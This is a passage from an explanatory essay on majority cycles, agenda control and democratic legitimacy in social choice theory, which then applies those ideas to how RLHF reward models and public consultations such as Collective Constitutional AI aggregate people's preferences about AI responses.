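Mackie disputes the factual basis of Riker's argument. He argues that people live in the same world and want many of the same things, so their preferences are similar enough that a Condorcet winner nearly always exists. He concludes that cycles, agenda control and strategic voting are not harmful, frequent or irremediable enough to trouble anyone who values democracy. If he is right about frequency, an observer who takes an election result to be the majority's choice will usually be correct, and Riker's doubt about every outcome looks excessive. Grofman (1993), in *Public Choice, Civic Republicanism, and American Politics*, likens the search for cycles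 to the hunt for the Loch Ness monster and adds that a cycle among the losing options does little harm.

Part of Mackie's case rests on a confusion, however. He took the stability of laboratory committees as evidence against the theorems of McKelvey and Schofield. But, as Ingham points out, the researchers had deliberately chosen preferences without a Condorcet winner. The experiments therefore show how people behave when preferences are cyclical, not how often preferences are cyclical. The surveys and ranked ballots are evidence of how often cycles occur, but mostly for candidates and parties. Spatial theory gives more reason to expect cycles when a legislature divides a budget than in those cases.

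Other critics of Riker, including John Dryzek and Christian List, suggest that deliberation can lead people to see a question along one shared dimension, which would make Black's theorem apply. Cynthia Farrar and colleagues found some support for this in a deliberative poll, where a sample of citizens discusses an issue before answering questions about it. Preferences became closer to single-peaked, but they had already produced a Condorcet winner before the discussion, so the study could not show that discussion removes a cycle. Agreement on what the dimensions are is also not enough, because if people agree that there are two, the core will usually be empty.

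Mackie suggests resolving the few cycles that arise with a rule that always produces a result, such as the Borda count or plurality voting. Patty and Penn object that these rules may choose different options, so the group would first need a way to choose between the rules.

### Manipulation without a cycle

In the 1970s, Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite separately proved that under almost any voting rule, a voter can sometimes get a better result by voting insincerely. If a rule works for every possible combination of voters' rankings, can produce at least three outcomes and never lets a voter gain by misreporting a ranking, it must be a dictatorship. A familiar example of insincere voting is the supporter of a small party who votes for a larger one to avoid wasting a vote.

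The theorem guarantees only that some voter, in some profile, could gain by misreporting their preferences. Grofman stresses that this does not make manipulation easy, and denies that strategic voting is lying in the ordinary sense. If voters' preferences always produce a Condorcet winner, a rule that elects it gives no single voter a reason to misreport.

Agenda control is harder to dismiss than cycles because it can work without one. The superintendent who proposed a budget of almost 80 million got it through even though 50 million would have beaten any other amount in a head-to-head vote. High turnout and sincere votes would not make that budget the majority's first choice. Mackie's claim that such problems have remedies is more useful here than his claim that cycles are rare, since the town could let someone else propose a budget. But the remedy works only if people notice what the superintendent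 is doing and have the power to change the procedure.

### Can voters still remove officials?

Riker's fallback raises much the same doubts. Suppose option a in the four-option profile is an incumbent, and b and d are possible challengers. The incumbent beats b but loses to d. The incumbent's record is the same in both elections, so whoever decides which challenger runs also decides whether voters remove the incumbent. A yes-or-no vote on keeping the incumbent could not cycle, but voters would still have to guess who the replacement would be.

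Riker could answer that he promised only a veto that is sometimes random. Ingham shows how weak that standard is with an example of an election in which officials roll a hundred dice after the count, and the incumbent leaves only if a challenger has won a majority and every die shows a six. The rule passes Riker's test because voters can remove the incumbent, but no incumbent would have reason to care what voters think.

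A stricter version would require that any majority be able to remove an incumbent with certainty. Ingham's next example meets this requirement too. Only members of a privileged class run for office, and they all favour the same unpopular policies, so voters can remove any incumbent but will get another with the same policies. Explaining what is wrong here requires saying that policy should respond in some way to what citizens want, the idea Riker had declared empty. Mackie, in *Plebiscitarianism against democracy*, likewise objects that Riker's liberalism amounts to the random removal of officials, and that its defence relies on a public good or popular will.

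Ingham concludes that Riker's argument is a weaker objection to direct democracy than to a system in which elected officials are supposed to act on the public's behalf, a view Riker would have disliked. In an assembly of all citizens, any majority can block a proposal by voting against it, whether or not a collective will exists.

A defender of Riker can still say that election results need only be somewhat related to officials' performance. If unpopular officials lose more often than popular ones, the threat of removal will have some effect, even if a few defeats are accidents. This argument is reasonable, but it defends voting on policy as well as elections.

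Riker also relied on constitutional limits on government, which he called "the main defense against populist excesses" in a passage reproduced in Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day* (2013). He and Barry Weingast argued that the instability of majority rule justifies stricter judicial review of legislation. Law & Liberty's *Does "Social Choice" Theory Support Heightened Judicial Review* replies that an outcome's stability has no consistent connection with its constitutionality. Courts with several judges also decide by majority, and Grofman argues that most of the problems people find in legislatures recur there. Coleman and Ferejohn objected that Riker gave no theoretical reason to expect less arbitrary results from liberal institutions.

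### Why losers might welcome a cycle

Nicholas Miller argued in 1983 that cycles can hold a democracy together, whereas everyone in the debate so far treats them as harmful. If every majority can be broken up, today's losers may be on the winning side tomorrow, so they have a reason to keep following the rules. Grofman and Uhlaner put the claim in terms of two kinds of stability, arguing that unstable majority preferences support a general willingness to accept the "rules of the game".

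Suppose a town has three neighbourhoods of equal size, and each wants a park. Each park is worth 5 to the neighbourhood that gets it and costs every neighbourhood 2 in taxes. The table shows what each neighbourhood gains or loses.

| Plan | North | South | East |
|---|---|---|---|
| No parks | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Parks in North and South | 1 | 1 | −4 |
| A park in North only | 3 | −2 | −2 |

North and South can outvote East and build two parks. But North and East prefer a park in North only, and South and East prefer no parks to a park in North only. So East can lose the first vote and still form a majority with either opponent. If North and South agreed on everything, East would have to wait for them to change their minds.

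Miller (1992), in *Pluralism, Separable Preferences, and Social Choice*, gives a short proof that wherever there is a majority cycle, every voter wins some head-to-head comparisons and loses others. The proof assumes an odd number of voters and no indifference. If one voter won every comparison, the majority relation would match that voter's ranking, and if one voter lost every comparison, it would be that voter's ranking reversed. Neither a ranking nor its reverse can contain a cycle.

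A group can also share out its losses without a cycle, by settling on a compromise. In Miller's example, three voters rank four options, from best to worst, as x, v, y, z; y, v, x, z; and z, v, y, x. Option v is the Condorcet winner and there is no cycle, but each voter loses when v meets their favourite and wins when v meets anything else. Miller doubts that being a permanent winner in this formal sense matters much in politics, since a voter whose favourite policy wins will hardly mind losing a comparison between two policies that never had a chance.

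According to Patty and Penn, Anthony McGann took the argument further by claiming that winners who know how easily they can be overturned will compromise and compensate the losers. He therefore distrusts institutions that suppress cycles, because they must favour some people or some options over others.

But losers can reasonably hope for a later majority only if the question comes up for a vote again. If the town's mayor closes the debate once North and South have voted for two parks, East pays 4 and loses its bargaining power, and the parks will be hard to remove once built. *Public Choice Defended* argues that an outcome can fairly be called arbitrary when some undemocratic or unappealing device has to settle a cycle. On this point, Riker's worry and Miller's hope concern the same preferences under different procedures, since a cycle gives losers another chance if they can reopen the decision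 but gives the chair power if only the chair can reopen it.

### Legitimacy when there is no best option

Ingham (2018) argues in *Why Arrow’s Theorem Matters for Political Theory* that the rarity of cycles, which critics cite against Riker, has no bearing on whether the populist view of legitimacy is correct. On that view, an election result is legitimate only if there was no available alternative that the people would have preferred. This is a claim about what legitimacy requires, so it should hold in imaginary elections as well as real ones.

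Ingham imagines an election with well-informed, sincere voters, decent candidates, an honest campaign and an accurate count. B wins under the Borda count, but one majority prefers A to B, another prefers B to C, and a third prefers C to A. Under the populist's principle, if "the people prefer" means that a majority prefers, no candidate could have won legitimately. Ingham finds this absurd, because nobody has done anything undemocratic, and concludes that the principle must be wrong even if no such election ever takes place.

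The case matters even though it is improbable. Philosophers routinely test principles against improbable cases, and this one requires only more voters of a kind that already exists, such as people who prefer both the left-wing and the right-wing candidate to the moderate. The problem also remains if votes express judgments about the common good, since majority judgments can form a cycle too.

The populist might instead say that the people prefer one option to another only when at least three-quarters of them do. But with four options and four equal groups that rank them abcd, bcda, cdab and dabc, three-quarters still prefer a to b, b to c, c to d and d to a. A higher threshold raises the number of options needed for a cycle, but only a requirement of unanimity rules cycles out.

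The Borda count avoids this by always putting at least one option on top, but it has a different drawback as a definition of the popular will. In the four-option profile it ranks b above a, by six points to five. If c drops out, a, b and d get three points each. No voter has changed their mind about a and b, but "the people" have gone from preferring b to being indifferent between them. A voting rule might reasonably work this way, but Ingham doubts that something with this property is still what people mean by the popular will.

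Ingham's argument depends on the words "only if". Under a weaker principle, a government would need a good reason to reject an option that is clearly the majority's choice, and any fair procedure would be acceptable when there is no such option. Ingham's imaginary election does not count against this principle, which may be all that most defenders of majority rule need.

### Giving reasons for an imperfect choice

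John Patty and Elizabeth Maggie Penn think Riker and Mackie both expect too little of democracy. For Riker it only removes bad officials, and for Mackie it only finds a best option that already exists. In *Social Choice and Legitimacy*, Patty and Penn start from the cases where no option is best. They argue that a government then owes its citizens a justification for the trade-off it made, and that the decision's legitimacy depends on that justification.

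Patty and Penn apply Arrow's theorem to conflicts between goals as well as between voters. In *Vieth v. Jubelirer* (2004), all the justices of the US Supreme Court agreed that severe partisan gerrymandering, drawing electoral districts to hurt a rival party, is incompatible with democratic principles, but they could not agree on how to recognise it. Compact districts may favour one party, and districts that treat the parties evenly may cut across towns. Four justices concluded that courts had no workable standard and should not decide such cases. Patty and Penn argue that politics needs institutions because of such conflicts, and that Arrow's theorem explains why they cannot all be resolved by argument.

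To justify a choice, a group has to explain why it chose that option and why it passed over others that seem better by the same standard. If the committee with the four-option profile chooses a, the majority that prefers d to a will ask why. The committee can reply that d loses to b, which loses to a. If it chooses c and someone asks about b, it has no such reply, because the only option that beats b also beats c. This fits Patty and Penn's conclusion that a legitimate choice always exists, though not every choice can be legitimate.

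But the committee could defend b or d in the same way as a. Giving reasons rules out some abuses of the agenda, but the chair can still steer the committee toward any of several defensible results. Giving reasons also makes a decision's legitimacy depend partly on how the committee reached it, so a committee that kept its deliberations secret could not defend its choice merely by showing that a good argument for it exists.

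### Facts and values in the dispute

The two camps disagree less than their rhetoric suggests. Riker accepted that natural cycles are rare, and Mackie accepts that they can happen. Patty and Penn agree with Riker that an outcome need not express a popular will, but they agree with his critics that it can still be legitimate.

Some of the unanswered questions are factual, such as how often majority preferences over budgets and bills are cyclical, and how often the losers of one vote win a later one. Better records of legislators' preferences would help answer the first, and a long history of who got what would help with the second. No record could settle whether a later victory makes up for an earlier loss, or how much discretion a chair may have before the result stops being the group's own. In Ingham's example, proof that cycles never occur would end the fear of unstable policy, but the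 populist would still need a better account of legitimacy.

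## How rankings of AI responses are combined

Developers of AI chatbots also have to combine many people's judgments into one decision. They train the language model that writes a chatbot's answers partly on people's choices between pairs of answers. Because people disagree about which answers are better, the training method acts as a voting rule, even if developers think of it only as a way to measure quality.

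### From comparisons to scores

The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) sets out its steps. The developer collects prompts, such as questions that users might ask, and has a model write several responses to each. Human raters choose between two responses at a time. The developer uses these choices to fit a reward model, a second program that gives any response a numerical score. The developer then trains the language model to write responses that score highly, with a penalty for departing too far from its earlier behaviour.

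The scores usually follow the Bradley–Terry model. If one response scores t higher than another, the predicted share of raters who prefer it is 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ). Equal scores predict an even split, a gap of 0.69 predicts that two-thirds prefer the higher-scoring response, and a gap of 2.2 predicts 90%. Fitting the model means finding the scores that make the recorded choices most probable.

*Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF* (Dai and Fleisig, 2024) explains how combining rankings of AI responses differs from an election. An election has a fixed list of candidates, and theorists often assume that every voter ranks them all. The possible responses to a prompt are practically unlimited, each rater sees only a few, and there is no guarantee about which raters compare which responses. The developer also needs more than a winner, because the reward model has to score responses that nobody has compared.

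### Why one score cannot represent a cycle

*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) uses an example in which two-thirds of raters prefer response x to y, two-thirds prefer y to z, and two-thirds prefer z to x. To match these shares, x must score 0.69 more than y, y must score 0.69 more than z, and z must score 0.69 more than x. Then x would have to score 2.08 more than itself. The closest fit gives all three responses the same score, so it predicts an even split on every pair.

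Kaizhao Liu and colleagues prove in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* that, without ties, scores can put the majority's choice higher in every pair if and only if there is no majority cycle. When there is a cycle, a different scoring formula would therefore not help.

### Score fitting and the Borda count

The fit still puts responses in some order. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) shows that when raters disagree, standard fitting ranks responses by their Borda count. A response's Borda count here is the share of raters who prefer it to another response, averaged over all the other responses. At the best fit, the average share that the scores predict for each response equals its actual average. A higher score always means a higher predicted average, so the scores rank responses in the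 same order as their Borda counts. Halpern and colleagues trace the underlying equation to a 1929 paper by Ernst Zermelo on tournament results.

In the four-option profile, the Borda count overruled a majority. It can do so even without a cycle, as Maura-Rivero and colleagues show with five people and three colours. Two people rank red first, then green, then blue. The other three rank blue first, then red, then green. Red wins the Borda count with 7 points, against 6 for blue and 2 for green, even though blue beats each of the other colours by three votes to two.

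The table compares the five people's preferences with the predictions of the best-fitting Bradley–Terry scores.

| Comparison | Actual share preferring the first colour | Predicted share |
|---|---|---|
| Blue against red | 60% | 42% |
| Blue against green | 60% | 78% |
| Red against green | 100% | 82% |

All five people prefer red to green, but only three prefer blue to green. With one score per colour, the fit can reflect red's larger win over green only by scoring red above blue, although most of the five prefer blue to red. If green is left out, only the comparison between blue and red remains, and blue scores higher. Whoever decides whether to include green therefore decides the winner, even though nobody likes green best and including it changes nobody's view of the other two.

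Maura-Rivero and colleagues tested this on a small version of Google's Gemma 2 model, using 2,048 simulated comparisons for each case. The model almost always answered red after standard training with all three colours, but almost always answered blue after training with only red and blue.

The last step of training can make a model almost certain to choose one response over another, even when their scores differ only slightly. In an idealised version of this step, a gap of t multiplies the odds of the higher-scoring response by eᵝᵗ, where β measures how strongly training favours high scores. The gap between red and blue is about 0.31. If the model was equally likely to give either answer before this step, the odds of red over blue become about 1.4 to 1 when β is 1, and 21 to 1 when β is 10.

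Raters could also gain by lying. If two of blue's three supporters claimed to prefer green to red, red would fall to 5 points and blue would win with 6. Dai and Fleisig consider this less pressing when there are very many responses and the result is a scoring formula, since a rater can hardly tell what effect a false answer will have.

### Where the Borda result stops holding

The result assumes that there are unlimited comparisons, that every pair of responses is equally likely to be compared, and that each response can have any score. If some responses appear more often than others, a response's count depends more on how it does against the more frequent ones.

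Many developers also collect several judgments on each pair and keep only the majority's choice. According to Halpern and colleagues, fitting scores to these labels ranks the responses by the Copeland rule, which counts head-to-head wins. Blue then comes first among the colours, with two wins to red's one. But in a three-way cycle each response has one win, so the scores are equal again.

In practice, reward models cannot score each response independently, because they calculate scores from features of the text. Luise Ge and colleagues proved that if the score is a weighted sum of fixed features, the fitted model can rank a response above another that every rater prefers, an error the Borda count never makes. This can happen because the same weights determine every score, and the weights that best fit the comparisons overall may get the unanimous one wrong. Developers often train the features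 too, but Alexandros Hollender and Sonja Kraiczy later found the same failure in more flexible models.

Critics object to the Borda count for opposite reasons. Maura-Rivero and colleagues want the majority's favourite to win, while Siththaranjan and colleagues worry about a minority with more at stake. In the latter's example, a chatbot advises students on college admissions, and most of its users come from high-income families. These users would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students pay for college, so training makes the chatbot mention the grants less. With only two responses to compare, the Borda count is the same as majority rule, so switching to the Copeland rule would not change the result. Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that no method can always identify the response with the highest average value to people from comparisons alone.

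### Cycles in theory and in data

Cycles become almost certain under impartial culture as the number of options grows, and Liu and colleagues extend this result to less uniform rankings. They assume at least three raters, each of whom independently draws a strict ranking of all the responses from the Luce model. This model gives each response a weight, and a rater fills the ranking from the top, choosing each response with a probability proportional to its weight among those that remain. The model reduces to impartial culture when all the weights are equal. If the weights all lie between two fixed positive limits, the chance of having no cycle shrinks exponentially as responses are added, and the chance that some response is a Condorcet winner also falls towards zero.

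The theorem depends heavily on the limits on the weights. When hundreds of responses have weights in the same range, many must be almost equally popular, and a small panel will order them nearly at random. If the list of responses is fixed and their weights are unequal, adding raters removes the cycles, because chance is less likely to decide a majority vote when there are more voters. The theorem therefore applies better to a few raters comparing many similar answers than to the preferences of a large population.

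Most measurements of cycles in comparison data don't concern human majorities. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), which presents a dataset of preferences between long answers, reports that when three language models judged answers in pairs, their choices formed a cycle in 4.7%, 12.2% and 15.3% of the cases that allowed a test. Each of these cycles comes from the inconsistent choices of a single model rather than from a majority vote.

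*Beyond Arrow* (2026) treats measures of performance, such as accuracy and speed, as voters choosing among language models. It finds at least one cycle in 51 of the 57 subjects of a widely used test. But it searched every set of three measures and counted a subject if any set produced a cycle, so the figure does not show how common cycles are.

Dong and colleagues come closer to counting cycles, using data on people's tastes in jokes and sushi and their choices between chatbot replies. They measured how badly a single score fits these preferences when the reward model uses coarse or fine descriptions of the options. Coarse descriptions treat different options as the same, which hides disagreements about them. Finer descriptions lost less information but exposed more disagreement that no single score could fit, and the total error was often lowest at an intermediate level of detail. This error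 doesn't show how many cycles there are, because a single score can fit badly even without a cycle, as in the colour example.

Measuring majority cycles directly would require several people to compare every pair among three or more responses to the same prompt. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) note in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* that developers often generate a new pair for each comparison instead. A response may therefore appear only once, in which case the data cannot reveal a cycle.

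Some developers also remove signs of cycles before training. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which describes a set of reward models, acknowledges that human preferences are often cyclical, but its models still give each response a single score. Its procedure corrects or gives less weight to comparisons that form a cycle and contradict a trusted reward model. This makes sense if the cycle comes from careless labelling, but if it comes from real disagreement, the procedure overrules one of the majorities.

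### Training towards an equilibrium

Nash learning from human feedback, which researchers at Google DeepMind introduced in 2023, compares responses in pairs instead of giving each one a single score. The developer trains a preference model to predict what share of people would prefer one response to another. The developer then trains the language model to write responses that more people would prefer to those of an opponent, often a version of the same model. The goal is an equilibrium, where no opponent can win more than half the time on average.

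For one prompt with a finite list of responses and no penalty for straying from earlier behaviour, this equilibrium is the maximal lottery described in the section on tournament solutions. In the experiments by Maura-Rivero and colleagues, a model trained this way almost always answered blue, with or without green on the list. When the simulated preferences formed a three-way cycle, it gave each colour about a third of the time. The standard method settled on green every time, though green had no more support than the others. These tests used one prompt with three one-word answers, so they are weak evidence of how well the method works on long responses.

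Liu and colleagues present the mixture of answers as a way to preserve minority preferences. But they also prove that, without ties, the equilibrium mixes answers only when there is no Condorcet winner, which means that majority preferences are cyclical. If 51% of people prefer one response to every other, the model always gives that response, and the preferences of the other 49% have no effect.

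A stronger argument for Nash learning is how well it serves people on average. Gölz and colleagues, whose results Halpern and colleagues summarise, measured this by the ratio of the highest average value people could get from responses to the average a method gives them, in the worst case that fits the raters' choices. The ratio depends on η, which measures how reliably raters choose the response they value more. When η is large, the ratio is about η/2 for Nash learning, and no method that sees only one anonymous comparison per rater can guarantee a smaller one. For standard training without the penalty, the ratio is at least about η, or twice as large.

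The method takes more computation than a reward model, which can rank 100 responses by scoring each one once. Comparing every pair takes 4,950 judgments. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) calls this amount of computation prohibitive for the early pairwise models. Users may also object to a lottery, because two people who ask the same question can get conflicting answers without knowing that a random draw made the difference.

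Siththaranjan and colleagues propose an easier change: estimating a range of possible scores for each response. A wide range suggests that raters disagreed or judged by different standards. They tested this on data that mixed judgments of helpfulness with judgments of harmlessness. A standard reward model ranked the harmful response higher 25% of the time on prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. A model that ranked responses by the low end of their range did so 13% of the time, and its accuracy in judging helpfulness fell only from 68% to 66%. The developer still has to reduce each range to one number before training, so the method cannot represent a cycle.

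### Near-duplicates and the choice of responses

Language models often write the same answer in several ways. Procaccia and colleagues prove that, under standard score fitting, adding a response almost identical to an existing one can substantially change the scores.

Procaccia and colleagues illustrate the problem with the prompt "Describe Paris". A language model wrote the descriptions and also played three types of rater, who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. Descriptions about romance had the highest average score at first, but adding near-duplicates to the set moved those about art into first place. They do not claim to show how often duplicates cause trouble in practice.

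One remedy is to give less weight to responses that resemble others. It treats responses as points in a space, and a response's weight is the share of the space that is closer to it than to any other response. Suppose the space is a square with responses at three of its corners, (0,0), (1,0) and (1,1). Their weights are 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. If a near-duplicate of the third response is added at (0.9,1), the two versions have a combined weight of 0.42, and the weights of the first two responses fall to 0.34 and 0.24. If all four responses counted equally, the two versions would have half the total weight. Near-duplicates therefore barely affect the weighted scores, but someone has to decide how to measure the distance between responses and which space of possible responses to use.

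Maximal lotteries handle exact copies well, but Halpern and colleagues note that near-copies can change the probabilities no matter how small the difference is. For example, if most raters slightly prefer one of two almost identical answers, that answer can receive all the probability the two would otherwise share. This matters little if both answers have the same content.

In the colour example, sampling can decide the result under standard fitting. Suppose raters split evenly between different versions of the same colour. Red then scores higher than blue only if green makes up more than a fifth of the sampled responses, no matter how the rest divide between red and blue. With one response of each colour, green's share is a third and red wins. If the developer samples three more versions of red, green's share falls to a sixth and blue wins. The extra versions hurt red because blue beats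 each of them by three votes to two.

Weighting by distance would undo the effect of the extra versions. If the three colours are equally far apart, each gets about a third of the weight and red wins again, although a majority still prefers blue to red. Even after removing duplicates, we still have to decide whether green should be on the list and how much a victory over green should count.

In practice, the language model that writes the responses largely determines this list. Raters seldom see answers that the model seldom writes, even if those answers would be popular. Procaccia and colleagues suggest grouping similar responses and comparing the groups, which would also provide more comparisons for each group than for a single response. A developer could then refit the scores with one group left out at a time. If leaving out a low-scoring group changes which response comes first, as leaving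 out green does, the result depends on both the developer's choice of responses and the raters' preferences.

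## Who writes the options in public processes on AI behaviour

Raters who compare AI responses can choose only among the responses they see. Participants in public consultations on AI behaviour face the same limit, though their options are often general rules rather than chatbot responses. Somebody drafts the first options, somebody removes unsuitable ones and settles the wording, and somebody turns the result into a rule for a model. Any of these decisions can change the outcome even if no participant changes their opinion.

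### A survey that participants could add to

In June 2023 the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit group, asked 1,000 Americans what they would want to ensure to keep AI safe for the public. OpenAI had agreed to consider the results and respond. According to the group's *Participatory AI Risk Prioritization* (2023), participants saw two statements at a time, chose the one they preferred, and could add their own.

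The organisers wrote 92 of the 136 statements in the final pool, and participants wrote the other 44. The five most popular all came from participants, which would have had about a 0.3% chance of happening if authorship made no difference. The organisers had designed their statements to guide the development of tests for language models, but the favourites included wider concerns, such as regulation and whether people understand AI. Participants' statements may have done better partly because moderation had removed the weakest submissions and partly because of their broad wording. For example, few people would object to the fourth most popular statement, about making sure that AI "is used to help (not hurt) people".

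The organisers also removed statements they could not act on, such as a submission that humankind should not be dabbling in AI at all. A statement at the other extreme, which called for getting rid of regulations and letting AI "run wild", stayed in the pool and came last. The survey is therefore good evidence that participants disliked the idea of unregulated AI, but it does not measure how many thought humankind should leave AI alone.

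Each statement's score came from its wins and losses, so it depended on the other statements in the pool, as in the Borda count. The Collective Intelligence Project averaged the scores within 15 categories that it had defined itself and concluded that people cared more about good governance than about any specific risk. A different set of statements could have produced different averages. According to Citizens Foundation's *AI Risk Prioritization* (2023), OpenAI's role was to send the survey to some ChatGPT users, attend a discussion with six participants and consider the findings.

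### Anthropic's public constitution

In another project that year, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project trained a model on the public's answers. At the time, Anthropic trained its Claude models partly on a constitution, a list of principles for choosing the better of two responses. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) describes an alternative constitution written from the statements and votes of 1,002 American adults.

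The organisers began with 21 seed statements, because participants in pilots without seeds had often been confused and proposed rules outside the project's scope. Seven of the seeds came from Anthropic's constitution. Participants could agree, disagree or pass on each statement. Before adding their own, they had to vote on at least 30 statements, or on all of them if there were fewer than 30. Participants submitted 1,127 statements. The organisers removed duplicates and nonsense, along with statements they judged hateful, irrelevant or too badly phrased to understand, which left 275. They counted "The AI should report illegal activity" as irrelevant because the model had no means of reporting anything.

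Software then sorted the participants into two opinion groups by their votes. A statement's score was the estimated share of one group that agreed with it, multiplied by the share of the other. The organisers took the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, the number in Anthropic's constitution. The cut-off was 0.723, so a statement with 90% agreement in one group and 80% in the other, which scores 0.72, would just have missed it.

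The organisers matched the length of Anthropic's document to reduce the risk that training would fail and to make the two resulting models easier to compare. These are sensible technical reasons, but they meant that the length of Anthropic's document determined how much agreement a public principle needed to be included. The organisers also merged similar statements, so that an idea would not gain weight just because several people had submitted it, and reworded the results as 75 instructions. Anthropic's own constitution still contained repetitions, including six uses of "harmless".

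Huang and colleagues think it unlikely that the seeds made a material difference, because so many statements survived moderation and only the first few voters were especially likely to see the seeds. A rough check of their appendix shows that nine of the 21 seeds reappear in the public constitution, some merged with participants' statements. The median statement scored 0.70, so somewhat fewer than half of all statements can have passed, and the seeds seem to have done about as well as the rest. Five of the seven seeds from Anthropic's constitution passed, a higher rate, but with so few statements the difference could easily be chance.

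The votes cannot show whether the seeds influenced what people wrote. When the survey opened, the pool contained only the 21 seeds, so the first contributors had to vote on all of them before writing anything, and later contributors read what the first ones had written. Testing for this influence would require a second group of participants who started from different seeds.

The scoring rule also shaped the constitution. Huang and colleagues give two examples of statements that failed because the opinion groups disagreed about them. Both were seed statements, one putting the common good before individual rights and the other putting individual liberty before collective welfare. The public constitution leaves that conflict unresolved, but it does favour the response with "the most good qualities". A rule that rewards agreement across groups will tend to select statements too general to divide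 anyone. The organisers acknowledge that people who agree on a principle may still disagree about how to apply it.

### OpenAI's prompts, answers and criteria

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a consultation with about 1,000 people in 19 countries on the Model Spec, the company's document on how its models should behave. OpenAI selected prompts on which opinions might differ and showed participants four answers to each. It generated three of the answers to span realistic opinions on how best to respond, and took the fourth from its model GPT-4o. Participants ranked the four answers and explained their choices, but did not comment on the Model Spec itself.

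OpenAI then had another model rank the same answers according to the Model Spec, and found that people agreed with that model about 80% of the time. Where they disagreed, a researcher and an automated system separately drafted possible changes to the document. Internal reviewers weighed these against safety policy, planned product changes and risks that could not be seen in the data. The company adopted some changes, deferred others and decided against others. It did not ask participants whether the final proposals matched what they had meant.

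The 80% figure depends on which answers people were given to rank as well as on their values. If one of four answers is plainly bad, nearly everyone will rank it below the others, and so will a model that follows the Model Spec. Agreement would probably be lower among four good answers that differed on a single disputed point. A high figure also cannot show that people would prefer the company's rule to one that none of the four answers followed.

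In *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), the same participants rated six ready-made criteria for a good answer to each prompt, from −10 to 10, and could add their own. Nobody else saw the additions, so each had only its author's rating. In one of the two scoring methods, a criterion's weight is its average rating multiplied by the fourth root of the number of people who rated it. A criterion that 16 people rated therefore counts twice as much as a participant's own criterion with the same average. Trusting 16 ratings more than one is reasonable, but the participants' criteria had no chance to collect more. In the 2023 survey, other people could vote on participants' ideas, and those ideas took the top five places.

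For the other method, Hitzig and colleagues cut the list from about 15 criteria per prompt to four at most, using a language model and human reviewers to merge similar criteria and drop those that conflicted. They acknowledge that the shorter lists often reflect the dominant views among participants. The two methods ranked about 90% of pairs of answers the same way, so this late filter made little difference for most pairs. But both lists came from the same pool, so comparing the methods cannot show how much the six ready-made criteria mattered.

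### Drafts that nobody reads

Language models can also write the options. The Habermas Machine, which Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues presented in 2024, takes a group discussing any topic and drafts statements that all its members might accept. Members first write their opinions. According to *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (Chooi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026), a language model then drafts 16 statements, a second model predicts how each member would rank them, and Schulze's rule picks a winner from the predicted rankings. Four runs of this kind produce four statements, so the system discards 60 of 64 drafts before anyone reads them. The members rank the remaining four themselves, and Schulze's rule picks the final winner.

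If the predictions are accurate and one of the 64 drafts is a Condorcet winner, that draft will win its own run and then the final vote, so the simulated votes do no harm. If majority preferences among the drafts are cyclical, the winner can depend on which drafts are in the same run. A wrong prediction can eliminate a draft that the members would have chosen, and they will never know it existed.

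Chooi and colleagues raise a different objection, that Schulze's rule lets a slight majority override a minority. Tessler and colleagues found that minority opinions influenced the winning statements on average, but this doesn't guarantee that any particular group will have influence. Chooi and colleagues therefore propose choosing from the proportional veto core, which Hervé Moulin introduced in 1981. Under this approach, every group of voters can block statements in proportion to its size. A group with 30% of the voters can block a statement if its members all prefer the same alternatives to it and those alternatives make up more than 70% of the possible statements. In general, for a group with a share t of the voters, the alternatives must make up more than 1 − t of the possible statements. The core consists of the statements that no group can block.

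A language model can write a practically unlimited number of statements, so "70% of the possible statements" needs a definition. Chooi and colleagues measure a set's share by how often a chosen model would produce a statement from it. They add a small tolerance, ε, so that blocking requires a set with a share larger than 1 − t + ε. The core is never empty when ε is positive.

The four-option profile from the first section, in which voters 1, 2 and 3 rank the options abcd, dabc and bcda, shows how much the outcome depends on the model that writes the statements. With no tolerance, one voter can block a statement if they prefer more than two-thirds of the model's output to it. Two voters can block it together if more than one-third of the output is better in both their rankings, and all three can block it if the model sometimes writes an alternative they all prefer.

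| Share of a | Share of b | Share of c | Share of d | Statement left in the core |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | b |
| 40% | 20% | 20% | 20% | a |
| 20% | 10% | 10% | 60% | d |
| 20% | Never written | 60% | 20% | c |

When the model writes all four statements equally often, each voter blocks their last choice, which leaves b. When a makes up 40% of the output, voters 1 and 2, who both prefer a to b, can block b. Voter 3 can no longer block a, because the other statements make up only 60%. In the last row, c survives because the model never writes b, which every voter prefers to c. Someone who knew the voters' rankings and controlled the model's output could therefore get any of the four results.

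Chooi and colleagues illustrate the benefit of their approach with a model that writes a neutral summary 99% of the time and insults a minority the other 1%. The minority can block the insult if it makes up more than 1% of the voters. Under Schulze's rule, a slight majority that liked the insult could make it win, however many neutral summaries there were. But the protection depends on how often the model writes the insult. If it did so 99% of the time, blocking the insult would take more than 99% of the voters.

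Chooi and colleagues accept that the voters must find the distribution of statements broadly acceptable. They suggest using a politically moderate model, or drawing voters at random and having a model write a statement from each one's point of view. The second method bases the distribution on the population, though a model still attributes to people statements they did not make.

They tested several rules on simulated voters, measuring the smallest tolerance at which nobody could block the chosen statement. For statements on abortion, the average was 0.001 under a rule designed to find the core, 0.011 under Schulze's rule and 0.087 when the statement with the most first-place rankings won. Each rule had access to only 20 of the 100 voters and 20 of the 100 statements, so a modest sample may be enough in practice. The worst-case formula in their proof requires almost 11,000 statements to guarantee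 a tolerance of 0.1 with 95% confidence.

Letting a model write the final statement directly worked badly when the voters were unusual. With only conservative voters, a model given only the topic of abortion wrote statements that needed an average tolerance of 0.28, compared with 0.18 for a statement picked at random. But the voters were language models playing roles, so these figures are weak evidence of how people would vote.

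### Ten ways to write and choose a statement

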